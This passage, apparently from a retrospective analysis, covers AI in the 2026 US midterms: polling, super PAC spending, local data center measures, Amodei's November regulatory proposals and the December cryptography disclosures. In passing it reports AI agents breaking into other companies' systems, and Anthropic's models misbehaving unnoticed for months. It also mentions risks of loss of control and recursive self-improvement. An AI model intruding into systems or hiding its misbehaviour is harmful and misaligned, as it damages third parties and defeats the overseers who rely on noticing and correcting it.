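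The warnings are more likely to have affected how much people worry about AI itself. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that concern was rising fast in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, about two weeks after the first of the warnings. But people had also just learned that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems and that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem in mathematics, and either piece of news could have alarmed people who hadn't heard the warnings.

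A longer comparison suggests that the warnings, if they had any effect, did not affect everyone the same way. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups heard the same executives make similar predictions over those three years, but only liberals became more worried. Conservatives may have listened to Trump instead, or liberals may have started to distrust AI because its makers were seen with him.

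An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would show Amodei's essay to one randomly chosen group, his essay about curing diseases to another, and something unrelated to a third, then ask everyone about AI, Amodei and their own senator. The polls and exit polls described here don't isolate the effect of executives' statements, and before-and-after comparisons can't either.

### What each party had to defend

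Republicans went into the election with a president whom *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) called perhaps the industry's biggest booster. His support tied the party to a promise of growth that few people believed. Only 13% of adults told Ipsos that AI had a big chance of creating many new jobs, and 52% saw little or no chance. Among Republicans, 17% saw a big chance.

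Most MAGA supporters agreed with Trump about AI but didn't want a data center near their homes. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% preferred a pause, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). But only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of home, as would 24% of all Republicans and Republican-leaning voters. In the Ipsos poll, 80% of MAGA Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. A Republican candidate who defended Trump on AI would please MAGA Republicans but risk losing some of the others.

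Democrats had an easier case to make, but the public had little trust in them on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Two weeks later, the Ipsos figures were 26%, 19% and 49%. Ipsos had found the parties roughly level in April, so Democrats had gained a small lead by October.

Murphy wanted to build on that lead by attacking Trump's closeness to technology billionaires. Senators Warren and Blumenthal gave him an example in an October letter, in which they demanded that the administration disclose how it came to weaken its plan for testing frontier models after executives objected.

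OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who objected in the spring to four and a half months of government evaluation and limited release, yet by September they were warning of catastrophe, which is awkward for their executives. The executives could reply that this was a bad rule and they would welcome a good one, or that events over the summer had changed their minds. Both replies are plausible, but judging them depends on the companies' exact objections, which remain unclear because the senators relied on press reports for what the companies said in private.

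Warren and Blumenthal were worried about what executives said to officials in private. An executive who took the advice in Axios's headline and stopped talking in public would not have addressed that complaint, and might have made it worse.

### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and their executives also spent money to influence the elections directly, mostly through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2026) reported that by June, super PACs connected with AI had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections and got very little in return across 35 races.

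The best-known was Leading the Future, a super PAC that Greg Brockman helps fund. Its top target was Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said it was the only race in the country up to then in which the industry's two sides fought each other, with Anthropic's side favoring broad regulation and OpenAI's favoring more freedom to innovate.

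The super PAC Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Bores, who narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, another supporter of AI regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher supported a moratorium on building data centers and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which Bores had sponsored.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that later attacked Anthropic's bill, told Axios that the money had backfired. He said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin opposed Leading the Future, and little-known candidates often rise from single digits as a campaign progresses. Still, attacks from technology billionaires clearly didn't ruin Bores's standing with Democratic voters, and they made him famous.

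In July, Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) described technology leaders putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, while employee-led groups with far smaller budgets argued for stronger oversight. After the election, Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that the well-funded pro-AI groups had struggled to turn their spending into victories. That doesn't prove that the money lost their candidates votes, because Democrats won nearly everywhere that year, and a super PAC that backed many Republicans would have had a poor record whatever voters thought of AI.

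### Data centers on the ballot

Voters in ten states decided 47 local measures about data centers on 3 November, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46, according to the pollster Alex Lundry, who built a website to track the measures. His *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) put that side's median share of the vote at about 77%. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the vote, counted 41 measures and two exceptions to the restrictive side's wins. Lundry's count came four days later and is probably more complete.

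In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning of 546 acres for a data center, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months before. Measures like this are unusually clear evidence of what people think of data centers, because they don't involve a candidate.

Opposition to data centers is limited evidence of how voters see AI leaders. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters' opposition to data centers rose from 40% for the country as a whole to 52% for New Jersey and 65% for their own town. Location would hardly matter if people opposed data centers mainly because they disliked Altman.

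Researchers disagree about what drives the opposition to data centers. Lundry thinks it's mostly the electricity bill. In a late-October survey of 1,952 registered voters by TrueDot.ai, 23% chose higher bills as their main worry about data centers, ahead of harm from AI and strain on the power grid, which tied for second at 15%. But researchers at Harvard's Salata Institute found that electricity prices seemed about half as important once they accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and the quality of life in a community. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as anything else they measured. People may name the bill because it is easy to explain to a pollster, when they actually object to living near a data center at all. Some of the TrueDot respondents who chose harm from AI may have been persuaded by the executives' warnings.

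Candidates used this opposition against their rivals. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites a Washington Post analysis that found candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their websites, most often in connection with data centers. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centers and beat Governer Greg Abbott, who had declared the state a global center for Google's data centers the year before.

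In an August memo, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Husted had spent years recruiting data centers to Ohio, and he would have had the same problem even if Amodei had never warned about extinction.

### How many votes AI moved

Surveys of voters give wildly different answers on how much AI and data centers counted, mostly because they asked different questions.

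| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major (23% crucial) |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers as a factor in the vote | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot.ai, first half of sample | How much candidates' positions on data centers influenced the vote | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| TrueDot.ai, second half of sample | The same, but only after a yes-or-no question about any influence at all | 33% influenced |
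| TrueDot.ai, whole sample | Most important issue in the vote | 3% data centers |
| NBC News poll, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% AI data centers |

In both large election surveys, about a quarter of voters called the subject crucial, and the AP Voter Poll covered some 80,000 people in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). NBC's figure of 56% is higher only because it also includes voters who answered "major".

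TrueDot's split sample shows how easily a question's wording can inflate such numbers. The firm assigned people to the two halves at random, so chance would explain a gap of only about four points, but the actual gap was 24. When a question assumes some influence, many people report some to be polite. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an obvious interest in a low number, but the comparison is hard to rig, and TrueDot reported the high number too.

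Voters in NBC's exit poll ranked several issues well above AI. 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked well above AI. Some voters might have heard Murphy's attack on Trump's billionaire friends as a complaint about corruption, though the poll doesn't show what they had in mind. CBS News (2026) concluded from its own exit polls that economic issues had hurt Trump's party.

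Even a voter who sincerely calls data centers crucial may have voted the same way as always. In *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), CBS News found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, and judged that the opposition had helped the party's candidates. But in its exit poll, 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats opposed a local data center. Suppose 100 voters include 40 Democrats, 40 Republicans and 20 independents who split evenly, and data centers affect none of their votes. About 75 of them would oppose a local data center, and about 57% of those opponents would still vote Democratic, because more Democrats than Republicans are opposed.

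The same problem affects a figure from Climate Power, an advocacy group. Its exit poll found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races, according to *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reported that voters in NBC's exit poll preferred Democrats on almost every issue, so some of the 21 points must reflect the party's general popularity that year.

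Some evidence also points against an effect. Reason noted that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't, and that campaign operatives from both parties had told the New York Post before the election that the message was performing poorly. Reason attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which left Democrats with little to distinguish themselves. Democrats in difficult states may also have been more likely to choose the theme. Brown and Hinojosa both ran in states that Trump had won comfortably, where a candidate could gain votes from an advertisement and still do worse than a Democrat in Massachusetts.

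Small effects could have decided close races. Every voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, so Brown's lead of about five points would have vanished if 2.5 in every 100 voters had switched back to Husted. Brown had made data centers central to his attack, in a state with 21 local measures on the subject. It's quite believable that the issue moved that many voters, though nobody has shown that it did.

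Some Republicans probably lost votes because of data centers, and one may have lost a Senate seat in Ohio. The evidence that anyone lost votes because of Altman or Amodei is much weaker, and these results contain no evidence that their warnings had that effect. In the race where a party committee identified an AI-related burden, voters complained about what a politician had invited into the state.

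## Amodei's November proposals and Washington's answer

Amodei did not follow Curi's advice to "do less". On Monday 30 November, five weeks after the article and eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he published another long essay asking Congress to restrain his own industry. Altman and Brockman published their essay on limits to superintelligence within hours. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week there was "no path forward without regulation".

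VandeHei and Allen, also writing for Axios, came to a different conclusion from Curi's: "Maybe we should believe them."

Amodei published his essay on a Monday, which avoided the complaint about weekend posts, but he again mixed hope with alarm. He began with his early work as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, before turning to the risks. That opening also annoyed Mowshowitz (2026), who worries about extinction and, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called it the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays because Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

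### What Amodei asked Congress for

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered an "early outline" of a law for frontier AI companies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, went through its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. They disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.
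2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, an internal use or a training run that presents an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company gives evaluators who work inside it roughly the access of an employee.
4. After a company trains a much more capable model, it waits before using that model to improve later ones.
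5. The government moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

This is much stronger than the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in October, which allowed only a federal court to stop a model, and only over an imminent catastrophe. Amodei now wanted officials to be able to stop a model before a company trained it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, thought the second and fifth principles together came close to a license to train. But Amodei also asked for a defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

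In September Amodei had suggested two ways to control the pace. Congress could cap the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, or it could block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. According to Parekh, Amodei now preferred the second because it rewards companies for making models safer.

Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause, and he favored caps on computing power. He doubted that officials could avoid contested decisions about whether a model is safe, because no one can measure the risk well. A cap needs no such decision, though it would slow careful and careless companies equally.

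### How the plan differs from a pause

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it ever stopped believing this was possible.

The waiting period shows most clearly how Amodei's proposals differ from a general pause. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days and wanted a qualified agency to have the power to extend it substantially. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March and had to wait 60 days, its researchers would have to use older models for capabilities work until 30 April. As Amodei worded the rule, the company could still use the new model for safety research, sell it to customers, and keep training other models.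 Under a general pause, it would stop training frontier models altogether.

He aimed the rule at what he called full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies have long used AI for small parts of this work, such as writing code that filters data. Amodei thought AI couldn't yet do the whole job but might soon.

The wait would delay AI progress by less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait after every new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total, because research would continue with a model only slightly behind the newest one. Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar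 work by three and a half to five months. The two estimates are similar partly because both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so neither confirms the other. But if they are roughly right, the initial wait alone would fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. To get that much time, an agency would have to lengthen the wait a great deal, or most of the delay would have to come from the fifth principle.

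Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait for itself. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving capabilities. Gould and Bostock put the resulting delay at 37 days. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the rest of the company's research continues.

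In September, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

Amodei presented the 14 days as an experiment and "a first small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. He also expects rivals to copy good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Rivals may well copy a 14-day wait, since it would burden them little. A wait long enough to matter would be harder to spread this way, which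 is a good reason to require it by law.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that Monday, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have thought that Congress wouldn't pass the plan, or that it would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

### Whether it is regulatory capture

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, believed the plan would hurt competitors. He called it "regulatory capture", the term he had used for Anthropic's strategy a year earlier, again meaning rules that start-ups can't afford to follow.

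In an argument that VandeHei and Allen quote, he said large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of complying, "especially when their product is a single model family", but he thought the system would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting. If assessing and testing one model cost $5 million, Anthropic might pay $25 million a year for five models, less than 0.05% of its revenue. A small firm that builds 200 custom models for hospitals and banks would owe $1 billion.

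But that firm would owe the money only if the law covered its models, and Amodei wrote his principles for frontier models and the companies that make them. So Sacks's objection depends on which models Congress decides to cover. It would matter, for instance, whether the law treats a business's modified copy of a frontier model as a new frontier model. A narrow definition would protect small firms, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

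The waiting period might even help Anthropic's rivals. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so its effect would depend on what a regulator compared them with. If the comparison was with the best model in the industry, the leader would have to wait while others caught up. Comparing each model with the same company's previous one would make every company wait, and the leader would probably keep its lead.

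Two other parts of the essay fit Sacks's theory badly. Amodei wanted federal law to let states go further in most areas, and he wrote that obeying it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company trying to use regulation to protect itself would want a single weak federal standard and immunity from lawsuits, which would be worth a lot of money.

His requests on China fit better. He wanted to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centers, and crack down on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). These measures would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. They also have a national security purpose that many people with no stake in Anthropic support, and they wouldn't burden the American start-ups Sacks worried about.

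Left-leaning critics had also warned in September against letting the companies write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei's November plan partly answers this objection. He wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", and his plan would give the decisions to government. The agency could still end up serving the companies it regulates, since it would need experts on frontier models and would probably hire many of them from those companies.

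Sacks had also asked in September why AI companies need government permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that they don't need it. But Amodei answered that one company's defection is enough to endanger the public, even if every other company is careful. Sacks's question is a better challenge to the size of Anthropic's voluntary steps than to the case for a law.

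Conservative commentary was also unwelcoming. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) wrote in the magazine National Review that Amodei had "once again" asked the government to impose his proposals on every frontier company. According to the article's summary, the proposals had met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". That is too sweeping, since Lifland supported the first three principles and liked the idea of waiting periods, and Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei on state laws and liability. Their main complaint was that he asked for too little.

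### What Democrats did with the insiders' alarm

Several senators had demanded restrictions five days before the essay appeared. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates had spoken to Axios, according to Mills.

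The next day, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said that "the people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm" and asked for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the subject off until next year. He was also criticizing his own side, since many Democrats had planned to wait for 2027 and a majority. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress had to act. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, demanded an immediate pause in advanced AI development.

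All four treated the warnings as a reason to act, and none asked the insiders to be quieter or complained about panic. Kelly's examiners closely resemble the evaluators in Amodei's third principle. Sanders, however, wanted the pause that Amodei rejected.

This doesn't refute what Curi reported in October, because none of the four is among the critics she named. The four were also reacting to employees' fears, not to a chief executive's essay, and people may find a warning more believable when it doesn't come from the person selling the product. A politician can also believe the warnings without wanting to be associated with Altman and Amodei. Van Hollen was both alarmed by the danger and angry at the companies for carrying on.

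The demands also required little political effort. Republicans controlled Congress until January, so the senators could call for immediate action without having to write a bill that could pass. Mills noted that the issue was gaining support among Democratic leaders ahead of the 2028 presidential election. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a possible candidate, had already outlined his own plan for regulating AI. But the hope of winning votes can also be a reason to act, and a senator who thought the warnings were a nuisance would probably not have repeated them.

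Amodei spoke out again, but no law followed. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the eleven weeks since his September essay had brought no new legislation or real enforcement. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI but that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful because she thought Republicans had seen how inaction had hurt them and might cooperate on safety.

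### The cryptography statement of 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about their next major discovery well before they told the public. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote in a joint statement that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026).

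On 2 December, three federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The companies confirmed three days later that the discoveries were theirs. Officials had time to publish their own warning first and to help decide what the companies would say. In October, Anthropic had also told officials before the public, but the SI Force had at most a day's notice of the report on the government websites.

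The two cases differ, however. In October, Anthropic had to admit that its models had misbehaved and that it had taken months to notice. In December, it reported a scientific achievement, which also gave defenders time to prepare. Companies have much less reason to delay such news, and researchers who find security flaws often warn those affected before publishing.

Outsiders can't verify the word "promptly", either. The companies wrote only that they had found the weaknesses "in recent months", and they won't publish exact discovery dates, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Officials presumably know the dates, and the accounts of that week include no public complaint from them about delay.

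There is also no evidence that Curi's article caused the earlier notice. Two weeks before she published it, the SI Force had ordered companies to report incidents immediately, and a company would want to discuss a flaw in widely used encryption with the National Security Agency (NSA) anyway.

This time, some of the mixed messages came from the government. The Rupture Brief reports that the three-agency statement of 2 December found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two. They may be compatible, since a flaw can be serious without being easy to exploit right away, but Congress would have criticized an AI executive who published both on the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that officials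 and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm fears, after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

Anthropic had added to the confusion on 30 November by separately disclosing that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind newer encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI urged everyone to move quickly to the government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They said the weaknesses they had just confirmed don't affect those standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's earlier papers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic disaster was imminent.

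To give the government time, the companies didn't name any affected algorithm, so bitcoin owners, for example, couldn't tell whether the mathematics protecting their coins was among the weak parts. The statement came out on a Saturday, but officials had been consulted on the timing, so regulators couldn't blame the companies alone for this weekend announcement.
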